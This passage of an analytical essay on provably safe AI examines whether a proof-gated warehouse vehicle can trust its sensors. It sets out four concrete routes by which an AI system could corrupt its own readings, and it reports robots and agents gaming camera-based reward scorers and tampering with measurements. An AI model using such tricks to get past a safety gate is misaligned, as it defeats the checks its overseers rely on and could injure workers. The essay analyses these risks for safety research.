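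He therefore suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved given a stated list of assumptions, and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can shorten the list. Manheim agreed and changed his title to match. Another participant liked the word "guarantee" because shops give guarantees too. But a shop's guarantee covers a repair or a refund if a kettle fails, and the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would expect a safety guarantee to mean more than that.

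The name Dietterich proposes would settle most of the dispute over wording. The remaining disagreement would be about how short the list of assumptions can get, and he expects the least progress on perception.

### How much the defenders claim

The defenders' claims vary in strength. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "provably physically impossible" for a system to violate a provable contract. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and describes harm itself as impossible according to the laws of physics. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. It may well be impossible for the warehouse vehicle to move without a valid certificate, provided nobody breaks into the hardware, but the vehicle can still obey that contract and drive into the glass.

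Tegmark and Omohundro support their position with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find. The argument is persuasive for a computer, because the axioms can in principle describe the whole computer. It is weaker for the warehouse. If the axioms leave open whether there is glass in the aisle, nobody can prove from them that the vehicle never hits anything. Adding the axiom "there is no glass" makes the proof possible even if there is glass in the aisle.

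Tegmark's policy proposal is more modest than his talk of impossibility. He wants to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks at least "quantitative safety bounds". He compares this to the rule that drug companies must know how often their products cause side effects, which they estimate from trials.

Ammann says that the approach does not promise 100% safety. She argues that the choice is not just between complete certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can also establish a limit on the probability of harm. She would confine the method to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe. She also says the method could contain only AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles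 by computation alone.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe narrow domains when arguing that the method is feasible, and dangerous general AI when arguing that it is important. He acknowledges that different people often make these two arguments, but the complaint still counts against the programme as a whole. Ammann's version is much easier to defend than Tegmark's, but it covers fewer of the situations that make people want a guarantee.

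### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas named in this debate is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical advisor, and Ammann has taken over as director.

According to Ammann, the programme was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Two of its original strands have since changed. One would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said this had come to seem much less necessary because he expected many of the capabilities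 to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand into the tools, which are meant to let many AI agents write and check formal models together.

The other change matters more for physical action. The programme had planned a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now says that this round will not go ahead and that the focus has moved to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. A newer call, open until 1 July 2026, asked for teams to verify security-critical systems or to attack them.

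ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to trouble with sensors, so it isn't an admission that the critics were right. But the change moves the main demonstration to a field where the sensor boundary matters much less, because a program's source code is already data and a verifier can read all of it. Ammann's best precedent also concerns software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter, but the proofs did not cover the helicopter's flight.

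Ammann still intends to extend the work to physical systems as the tools mature, and her list of possible applications includes medical devices, aircraft and robots that work around people. For some of these she has in mind a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. It is uncertain whether the programme will get that far, and she has left open whether to fund another round of applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

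## Can an AI system shape what its own sensors report?

The sheet of glass is in the aisle by accident, and how often that happens doesn't depend on the AI system's plans. It would depend on them if the system could cause such situations itself. Longer distance readings benefit the system even if it has no aim of hurting anyone, because the gate then lets it drive faster. Under the stopping rule, a clear distance of 6.0 m allows 4 m/s, while 1.5 m allows only about 1.65 m/s. If the developers train the system to deliver as many pallets as possible, any habit that lengthens the readings improves its score. Training will tend to strengthen that habit even if the system has no concept of a sensor.

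### Four routes to a misleading reading

An AI system can shape what its sensors report by changing the scene they measure. Suppose the vehicle moves polished steel panels and sets one down at 45 degrees where a side aisle branches off. When the vehicle comes back, its laser pulse hits the panel 1.5 m ahead, bounces into the side aisle, travels another 4.5 m to a rack and returns the same way. The rangefinder reports 6.0 m instead of 1.5 m. Every command that put the panel there avoided collisions and had a valid certificate.

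It can also change the device. Suppose the rangefinder sits 10 cm above the floor, low enough to detect an empty pallet 15 cm high. The vehicle takes a ramp too hard, which tips the bracket up by 2 degrees but changes nothing inside the rangefinder. The beam now rises 3.5 cm per metre, so it passes over the pallet at any distance beyond about 1.4 m. At 2 m/s the vehicle needs 2.0 m to stop, so it detects the pallet too late and hits it at about 1.5 m/s.

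More subtly, the system could exploit the software that interprets the signal. Isolated short echoes often come from dust, so the software might ignore any obstacle that does not appear in three scans in a row. A vehicle that swings its nose slightly from side to side could repeatedly catch a thin post in two scans and miss it in the next, and the software would discard the post as dust.

Finally, the system can choose what gets observed. Suppose the rangefinder sits on a turntable that the AI system steers. Two seconds ago it pointed left and measured 6.0 m, and it has pointed right ever since. The reading was correct when taken, but a worker walking at 1.6 m/s could now be 3.2 m closer. A gate could account for this by subtracting 1.6 m for every second of a reading's age, but only if each reading comes with a trustworthy time and direction.

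Outsiders can influence what sensors report in similar ways. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots run by language models, lists deceptive signs, altered terrain, and sound at a motion sensor's resonant frequency. An outsider has more tools to choose from than the vehicle does, but first needs access to the building.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents the best-known statement of the problem as a thought experiment. A building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good,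 and a search procedure looks for action sequences that they would approve.

Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. The search does not favour the sequences that protect the diamond. The proof-gated vehicle replaces the human judge with a checker that catches every logical error but has much less information than a person watching a video.

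Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they wouldn't rely on them. The approach may fail against a sufficiently capable system carrying out a complicated plan, and any success would be a matter of luck with that particular system. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

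Both reasons follow from the fact that the search works against whatever evidence the judge receives. A tenth camera rules out plans that fool only nine, but not plans that fool all ten, and no judge can distinguish two states that produce identical readings. A later essay, *Is ELK enough?*, describes the extreme case, a plan that makes every sensor show what it would have shown if the system had done nothing. In practice, each extra camera may make the remaining plans much harder to carry out, which should matter to a warehouse owner. The claim in the thought experiment is only that adding cameras won't necessarily eliminate every such plan.

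Christiano and colleagues would rather get the information from the AI system. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone, the predictor must in some sense represent the fake. They therefore propose adding an output, called a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer.

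Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that. Their answers are identical on the simple cases and differ exactly when the footage would fool a person. If the human labels contain any mistakes, the reporter that imitates people fits those labels better. In 2021 the three authors hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

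The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later idea, testing whether the diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason". Normally, the sensor reads 6.0 m because the pulse went straight to the pallets and back. If the system predicts 6.0 m because of a steel panel, the reason is different, and a test of the system's internal workings might reveal that. Passing such a test would support the premise that the readings are accurate, but the result would be evidence about a neural network and could not go into the certificate as a proof.

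### From a simulated hand to real robots

The classic example of the problem comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In the method it describes, people watch two short clips of a robot's behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the robot learns by trial and error to maximise that reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper on the method, people needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

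A simulated robot being trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. They gave no figure for how often the robot did this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the single camera angle and warns that the problem gets harder when the evaluator is another machine. The robot probably did not plan this behavior, since it began by moving at random and training kept whatever people approved of.

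Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later turned the diamond story into a test for methods of detecting "measurement tampering", its term for interfering with several measurements of an outcome so that they all falsely indicate success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets. In one of them, short Python programs create a vault containing a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" then act on it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has already overwritten the other two checks, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe.

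The detector learns from 5,000 simple programs with no measurement tampering and from 20,000 harder ones without the true answers. Among the harder programs, 40% pass all three checks honestly and 10% pass them falsely. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random honest case above a random false one. The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so the benchmark measures how well people can detect it, not how often an AI system would attempt it.

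Work from 2026 extends the problem to physical robots, mostly because developers now use AI models to score robots from camera images. These scores can be badly wrong even before a robot has learned to exploit them. In *RoboReward* (2026), the model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and two out of five to one that had succeeded.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot learns from such scores alone. Robots in simulation and on a real tabletop attempted 40 tasks, starting from random movements, while the researchers measured true success separately. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the scorer, robots often earned high scores while almost never completing the task. They learned to place the camera or the objects so that the scorer confidently reported success. One of the two cameras was on the robot's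 wrist, so moving the arm also changed that camera's view.

Robots reached a 50% success rate on 24 tasks when SOLE-R1, the team's own model, did the scoring, but on only 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. The team reviewed 100 attempts by hand and found that detecting a success that had not happened was the main error in 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 9% of those with SOLE-R1. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were spread over several models. SOLE-R1 was much easier for robots to exploit when the team left genuine failures out of its training. Newer general models may do better, but Schroeder and colleagues still say that a physical robot needs external constraints and monitoring.

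In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the failure they studied was opening the upper one instead. They trained the arm's control policy in simulation, using either scores from Robometer, a model that judges camera images, or the simulator's record of whether the task was done. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

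| What the policy learned from | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on camera scores made the robot better at its task but also raised its rate of wrong-drawer failures from 10.0% to 24.2%. The size of this increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 percentage points, but the same pattern appeared in simulation with many more trials and with a second scoring model.

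In the type of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, the ideal policy multiplies each outcome's original frequency by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The outcome's score is r, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its original behaviour. Suppose a robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If the scorer cannot tell a wrong drawer from a right one, and training doubles the weight of both, the new rates are about 26%, 21% and 53%. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common, while failures that look bad on camera become less common.

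An ordinary accuracy check misses this problem. In simulation, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failures were all cases of the robot moving the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. The correction was to redraw the camera images so that any object not named in the instruction appeared in its original place, and the robot got no credit for moving the wrong drawer.

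This matters for the gate even though the arm never touched a camera or hid anything, because the frequency of an error depends on the behaviour of the system that benefits from it. Someone who measured an 8.3% failure rate before training and relied on it afterwards would have been wrong by a factor of almost three. Earlier, the frequency of glass gave a bound on the chance of a false premise, but for errors that the AI system can influence, that bound holds only while the system's behaviour stays the same.

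Software agents have the same incentive to interfere with measurements. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that agents in a small simulated world learned their task in all 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they also had an action that reset their own reward signal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June and August 2026 that advanced models cheat on tests or probe the software that scores them. These were all digital settings, where interfering with a measurement may take only a few lines of code.

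None of the robots had to get past a proof-gated actuator, and they exploited a training signal, not a premise in a safety proof. The table also suggests a partial remedy, since training on true task completion hardly increased wrong-drawer failures. A warehouse could likewise reward its vehicle using independent records of deliveries and collisions. But a system rewarded for real deliveries would still gain from longer readings, because they would let it drive faster.

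### The best reply is an induction

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can answer with a proof by induction, reconstructed here for them, that makes sensor accuracy part of the safety specification. Let Tₜ be the statement that the readings at step t are within e of the true values.

1. A technician inspects the sensors before the shift and establishes T₀.
2. At each step, the gate permits a command only if its certificate proves two things for every state compatible with the readings: the vehicle will not hit anything, and Tₜ₊₁ will be true.
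3. Therefore Tₜ is true at every step.

This argument is strong because the command that first corrupts a reading comes up for approval while the readings are still accurate. If the world model is sound, no certificate for that command can exist, so the gate blocks it. Nobody has to detect a deception in progress or find out what the AI system knows.

For the vehicle, the second step would produce rules such as a speed limit on ramps to protect the bracket and a ban on leaving steel panels where they can deflect the beam. Dalrymple and colleagues already ask for a world model that covers every relevant effect, which would now include effects on sensors. The induction requires less than the isolation that Ciliberto and colleagues assume, because the vehicle may influence its sensors as long as every permitted influence is harmless.

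Wear and dust can still spoil a reading even when no command is to blame, so the technician has to come back. Regular inspection also matters because a corrupted sensor usually stays corrupted. If the bracket tips, every later certificate relies on bad readings. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents that rewrite the software around them. Later versions inherit an earlier version's tampering, so the failures build up.

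The earlier figures were ten commands a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error in each. If an error now corrupts the rangefinder in a way the model leaves out, the chance that this has happened by the end of an eight-hour shift is about 25%. With hourly inspections, the chance would rise to only about 3.5% before each inspection. A board at a known distance from the entrance to each aisle would let the vehicle repeat part of the inspection on every trip, but it would not reveal a steel panel further along.

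### Where the induction breaks

The weakest point of this approach is the world model. Proving that a command keeps the readings accurate requires a model of how objects reflect light, how racks vibrate and where dust settles, as well as where everything is. Designers could cautiously assume that any load might deflect the beam, map where the vehicle has set down each load, and keep the vehicle away from those places whatever the rangefinder reports. That rule is sound for panels and takes up only some floor space, but designers can take such precautions only against effects they have thought of.

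The one-in-a-million figure is also too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the system chooses commands at random. Training on Robometer's scores made the robot arm's wrong-drawer failures much more common, though no one intended this. Similarly, an omission that almost never matters for random commands could often matter for the commands a capable system finds useful.

Effects that pass through people are even harder to handle. A vehicle might keep stopping for a plastic strip curtain until, after a week, a worker tilts its rangefinder upwards to keep it moving. Every command was safe, and the AI system never touched the sensor. A sound model has to allow for everything a worker might do, including tilting the rangefinder after any command. No command would then pass the second step of the induction, so the vehicle would never move. Assuming instead that workers leave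 the sensors alone makes the guarantee depend on staff discipline. Other machines raise the same difficulty, because a vehicle that can send messages could send an ungated forklift a request to move a panel into the aisle.

Even if the induction succeeds and every reading is accurate, the system can leave a gap in the safety guarantee by choosing which readings to take. Statistical premises are much more exposed to this problem than worst-case rules, which are fairly safe from it. If a command is safe in every state that fits the readings, it doesn't matter how the system got them, provided their times and directions are right.

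Suppose the vehicle keeps the 2.0 m meant for stationary obstacles, because records show that somebody steps out in front of it on only one trip in 10,000. The recorded trips were spread evenly over the warehouse's 100 aisles, but all the incidents happened in the aisle beside the canteen, so the rate there is one in 100. If that aisle is the quickest way to the loading bay and the system learns to use it every time, the risk per trip goes up a hundredfold without any false readings. The warehouse could work out the rate separately for each aisle, or require the extra 2.4 m for a walking person everywhere and accept slower deliveries.

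### Sensors that erase their keys

Hardware can make some of the induction's assumptions more believable. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss shielded devices that detect attempts to open or alter them and respond by erasing their cryptographic keys ("zeroisation"). A device might monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and follow a precise contract for when to warn other devices and when to delete data. If someone opens the vehicle's rangefinder, it erases its key and can no longer sign its readings, so the gate rejects them.

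Signing camera images exposes tampering in the cable only if the signing key is in the camera. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes a device fitted into the cable between a camera and its processor, which can change the images on the way and bypass every integrity check in the software. If the camera signs each image before sending it, the altered image fails the check, but if the processor does the signing, it signs the altered image. The paper also finds that no component in the robot system it studies keeps signed records of the data it handles, so investigators could not tell after an accident whether a false reading or a bad plan caused it.

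A sealed case doesn't stop the whole unit from tipping on its bracket, but an acceleration sensor inside could detect this. A tilt of 2 degrees changes the pull of gravity along the beam by about 0.34 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² would mask that change, so the vehicle would have to stand still on a level floor for the check.

Sealing the device doesn't help with the steel panel, the dust filter or the canteen aisle, because in all three cases the device works as designed. Even for the device itself, Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that it would detect every physically possible attack, and they list this among their open problems.

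They also point out that self-destructing hardware lets an attacker disable the vehicle by setting off the tamper detector. An AI system that controls the vehicle could do the same by driving it into a rack. In a warehouse this means a lost shift, but a drone that loses its only trusted sensor in mid-air has to land without it.

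## Do redundant and diverse sensors fail separately?

A drone with two trusted sensors can lose one and keep flying. A second sensor also lets the gate compare their readings, and Tegmark and Omohundro base their idea of "provably valid sensors" on such comparisons. Their eventual goal is extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, backed by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs. They say this needs a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor data.

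Matching readings are strong evidence only if the sensors rarely go wrong together. How often they do depends on whether the errors are accidental or caused by a system trying to get past the gate.

### What independence is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². One of their examples is a driverless car that detects objects separately with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). The method comes from fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts.

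Suppose the warehouse vehicle has two rangefinders, and each gives a badly wrong reading on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both are wrong on one trip in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Testing alone could hardly establish such a low rate. To be 95% confident that failures occur on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the manager needs about 3,000 trips without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. Assuming independence lets the manager claim the one-in-a-million rate after little more than 3,000 trips, but the true rate could be much higher if the assumption is false.

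A common-cause failure is one event that makes several supposedly independent components fail together, such as a dip in the power supply or a bad software update. If 5% of each rangefinder's failures have a cause that also disables the other one, the pair fails on

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000050 + 0.000001 = 0.000051

of trips, which is about fifty times worse. The 5% is only an illustration, but almost the whole result comes from it. A third rangefinder exposed to the same causes would lower the figure from 0.000051 to 0.000050, whereas with full independence it would bring the rate down to one in a billion. To keep the pair's failure rate below two in a million, shared causes could account for no more than about one failure in 1,000, and confirming that would again take more than a million trips.

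Two sensors can also fail together without a single event that breaks both. Suppose the aisles are dusty on 1% of trips, and each rangefinder fails on 9% of dusty trips but on only 0.01% of the others. Each still fails on about one trip in 1,000 overall. Even if the two failures are independent on dusty trips, both rangefinders fail on at least 0.01 × 0.09² = 0.000081 of all trips, about eighty times the rate if their failures were independent across all trips. If the AI system came to choose dusty aisles for half its trips, both would fail on about one trip in 250.

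Consistency checks catch more unrelated faults than these figures suggest, because two wrong readings must also match to pass. If each faulty rangefinder returned a random distance between 0 and 10 m, the two would fall within 20 cm of each other only about 4% of the time. A gate that blocked action on mismatched readings would then accept a false pair on about one trip in 25 million. But a shared cause often makes the wrong readings match, as when two identical rangefinders facing the sheet of glass both return 6.0 m.

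### Majority voting and its alternative

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Three sensors allow a majority vote. Suppose the pallets are 2.4 m away and three rangefinders return 2.4, 2.5 and 6.0 m. A rule that discards the outlier removes the 6.0 m reading, and the gate correctly permits 2 m/s.

Suppose instead that the readings are 2.4, 6.0 and 6.1 m, and only the first is correct. The same rule discards it, and the gate permits 4 m/s. If the vehicle is already moving that fast when an emergency stop begins, it travels 2.0 m before the brakes take effect and hits the pallets at about 3.8 m/s. The rule fails here because two rangefinders are wrong. It would be sound if at most one were wrong, because no distance near 2.4 m would then be compatible with the readings.

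The vehicle's gate could always use the shortest reading instead of taking a vote, because underestimating the clear distance only delays a vehicle that can safely stop. The gate would then use 2.4 m in both cases, and the vehicle could hit the pallets only if all three rangefinders read too long. However, any rangefinder that reads too short can stop the vehicle, so three of them would cause about three times as many needless stops as one.

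This works only if one direction of error is safe. Neither direction is safe for a sensor that measures an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Airbus A320 has protections that keep pilots from raising the nose too far. A reading that is too low can leave these protections inactive when they are needed, and one that is too high can make them push the nose down in normal flight. The A320 has three of these sensors, and its computers reject a value that differs too much from the other two.

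### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Flight 888T was a check flight before the airline returned the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand. According to two investigators from the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the flight, although the procedure required them to cover the angle-of-attack sensors first and they had not. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise (David and Sartorius (2011), *Hands across the sea*).

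According to the BEA's final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010, quoted in Albright 2016), the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both ordinary values for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the sensors stuck at nearly the same time and at nearly the same value. Sensors that freeze at the same moment are likely to match, since each keeps the value it had when it froze.

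About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the protections. The Airbus manual specified about 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet. The protections did not activate, because two sensors still indicated an angle of about 4 degrees. The crew waited while the speed fell to 99 knots and the stall warning sounded. The captain lost control during the recovery, and the flight recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first warning.

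The sensors were only one cause. The crew had no training for this kind of flight, and the captain did not correct the setting of the horizontal stabiliser, which had moved fully nose-up. The aircraft had also flown for 40 minutes with two stuck sensors and no apparent trouble, and the false readings became dangerous when the crew started relying on the protections.

Two other indications on board were correct. The stall warning sounded close to the right angle of attack, so the BEA concluded that the third sensor was working. One working sensor was therefore apparently enough to trigger the warning, but not the protections. The other indication was a cockpit message to check the gross weight, which nobody noticed. It appeared because one computer's estimate of the aircraft's weight, based on the angle of attack, had diverged from another's calculation, based on the take-off weight and the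 fuel used. Water in an angle-of-attack sensor doesn't affect a calculation based on fuel, so comparing the two weights exposed a fault that comparing similar sensors had missed.

Regulators had known for years that these sensors could fail together. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) required inspections or modifications on A320s, in case two sensors moved to high angles at once and made the aircraft pitch down. A later directive, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Angle of Attack Sensors*, describes an A321 on which two sensors became blocked during a climb, which activated the protection. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* appears to describe the same event. It reports that the computers had already rejected the third air data unit, and that turning off a second one ended the protection.

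These cases suggest that a calculation that assumed independent failures would have been much too optimistic for three similar sensors that one crew washes on the same day. They don't provide a rate of common-cause failure, because they leave out the single failures that voting handled.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Failure rates help little against an attacker who can choose which sensors to corrupt. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, therefore ask how many sensors an attacker can corrupt before it becomes impossible to recover the true state from the readings. This analysis is part of the formal framework that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

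Their model has two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state of the machine, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The matrix C gives the readings that the p sensors should produce in each state, and y is their actual readings. The difference, e, is zero for an uncorrupted sensor. Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the attacker corrupts at most q sensors, and they put no limit on the size or pattern of the false data.

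They prove that the state is recoverable after T steps if and only if any two different states produce different readings in more than 2q sensors during those steps. The designer must therefore be able to remove any 2q sensors and still work out the state from the rest.

Two rangefinders show why the number is 2q rather than q. If they return 2.4 and 6.0 m, the pallets may be 2.4 m away and the second rangefinder corrupted, or 6.0 m away and the first one corrupted. Both explanations require only one corrupted sensor and fit the readings equally well. A third rangefinder breaks the tie by majority vote. The method can never tolerate half of the sensors being corrupted, however many there are. Taking readings at more time steps can raise the number of corrupted sensors it can tolerate, but only until there are as many time steps as variables in the state.

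The highest possible q depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every combination of A and C reaches the upper limit, the largest whole number below p/2, which is two for five sensors. But suppose the warehouse vehicle has three rangefinders and two wheel-speed sensors. Two states that differ only in the distance to the pallets produce different readings in the three rangefinders and identical ones in the wheel-speed sensors. Three is more than 2q only if q is at most one, so this vehicle can tolerate one corrupted sensor, not two. "Almost every" is used here in a technical sense that excludes special cases, and a machine whose sensors measure separate things can easily be one.

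Checking a particular design can require examining every subset of its sensors, which is quick for five sensors (32 subsets) but soon becomes impractical as the number grows. Recovering the state optimally is also computationally hard in general, so Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that may correct fewer errors. Neither problem matters much for a vehicle with a handful of sensors.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The equations must be linear, and the designer must know A and C exactly. The basic result also ignores noise, though *Secure State Estimation* (2015) includes it. Finally, the attacker must keep to the same set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. That is reasonable for hacking but less so for changes to the scene. As the vehicle turns, a steel panel in the aisle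 could mislead its front rangefinder and, shortly afterwards, a side one.

They also show that engineers can often raise the tolerable number to its maximum by changing how a controller reacts to the state. But their scenario assumes that a local controller receives readings no attacker can alter, and that only the links to a supervisory computer are vulnerable. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI would object that the controller's readings may not be trustworthy.

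The theorem doesn't establish that q is small enough. A certificate could include the entire calculation, and the hardware could check every line, but "at most q sensors are wrong" would still be an unproved premise. The theorem also counts every wrong sensor, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so if a sheet of glass causes errors in three laser rangefinders, all three count toward q.

The new premise is still weaker than the old one, and so more likely to be true. With one rangefinder, the gate relies on a reading that is wrong on one trip in 1,000. With three, it relies on at most one being wrong, and this premise fails on only about three trips in a million if the faults are independent. If 5% of failures disable all three, the premise fails on about 53 trips in a million, still almost twenty times less often than with one rangefinder.

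These figures do not apply to a capable AI system that affects its own sensors. A trick that works on one rangefinder will probably work on two more of the same model, so the system may be able to corrupt either all of a vehicle's identical sensors or none of them. It would be hard to justify assuming that it can corrupt exactly one.

### One object that deceives several sensors

Most driverless cars combine data from several kinds of sensor, a method called sensor fusion. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that fusion protects a car only if an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once. They presented their work as the first study of the security of fusion-based perception, and found a way to deceive both camera and lidar simultaneously with a single physical object.

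They 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real cameras and lidar. The attack was robust to changes in the target car's position and transferred to other fusion algorithms. The attacker needs no access to the car or its software while it is driving and only has to leave an object in the road. Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so the result shows that different kinds of sensors can fail together.

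The most recent overview, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. In 41 of them, the attack altered what went into a sensor. In only six did it interfere with the stage that combines the sensors. The review describes one attack in which objects deceived camera, lidar and radar together and got past redundancy checks. In another, false lidar data stayed consistent with the camera's view, which makes it harder for a consistency check to detect. Khan and colleagues also simulated their own coordinated attack on camera and lidar, which created convincing "phantom" obstacles that defences for single sensors did not catch.

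For the warehouse vehicle, a phantom obstacle is much less dangerous than a hidden one. If the gate uses the shortest reading, a phantom only makes the vehicle stop, although sudden braking on a road can cause a crash. The attacker has to hide a real obstacle from every sensor to get the gate to approve a move that causes a collision.

A vehicle's risk of missing an obstacle depends on the fusion rule its software uses to combine sensor detections. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a nonexistent one in 1% of empty scenes, with independent errors. If the software accepts an obstacle only when both sensors detect it, it misses about 2% of obstacles and almost never stops unnecessarily. If either detection is enough, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but stops unnecessarily in about 2% of empty scenes. Under the first rule, an attacker can hide an obstacle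 by deceiving either sensor, but a car maker still has a reason to choose that rule because fewer unnecessary stops make the ride smoother.

There is little evidence on defences. Khan and colleagues count 16 papers that propose a defence based on several sensors, but found no experiments showing that the recommended fusion could withstand the attack. Several of these papers demonstrated an attack on one sensor and then suggested adding others. The evidence for the attacks is also limited, because most of the studies used recorded data or simulation. A success rate measured on recorded images is a poor predictor of how often an attack would work on a moving vehicle, and a worse one if the vehicle's gate uses the shortest reading.

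Attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume that the attacker knows the target's software in detail. That assumption is much more plausible for an AI system that drives the vehicle and receives its sensor readings all day than for an outside attacker.

### Which differences between sensors matter

Sensors can differ in physical principle, location, manufacturer, and who controls them. These differences protect against different failures, and the examples of the sheet of glass and the steel panel show that the protection is uneven.

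Suppose the warehouse adds a sonar next to the laser rangefinder. Sound bounces off glass, so the sonar correctly measures the distance to the sheet 1.5 m ahead. But a smooth steel panel reflects sound much as it reflects light, so the angled panel would probably make the sonar return 6.0 m too, and the consistency check would pass. Moving either sensor to the other side of the vehicle would not help if the panel is wide enough, because the reflected rack would appear at the same distance from there.

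A ceiling camera would have a better chance of detecting the panel, since it looks from a different direction and might pick up the panel's edges, but it could easily miss clear glass. The table gives the likely result of adding each of four sensors. The last two columns refer to the tipped bracket described earlier, which makes the laser pass over a low pallet, and to a faulty update from the maker of the first rangefinder.

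| Second sensor | Glass sheet | Angled steel panel | Tipped bracket | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical laser on the same bracket | Misses it | Misses it | Misses the pallet | Fails too |
| Another maker's laser on the same bracket | Misses it | Misses it | Misses the pallet | Still works |
| Another maker's sonar on the same bracket | Detects it | Probably misses it | Probably detects the pallet | Still works |
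| Another maker's camera on the ceiling | May miss it | Probably detects it | Detects the pallet | Still works |

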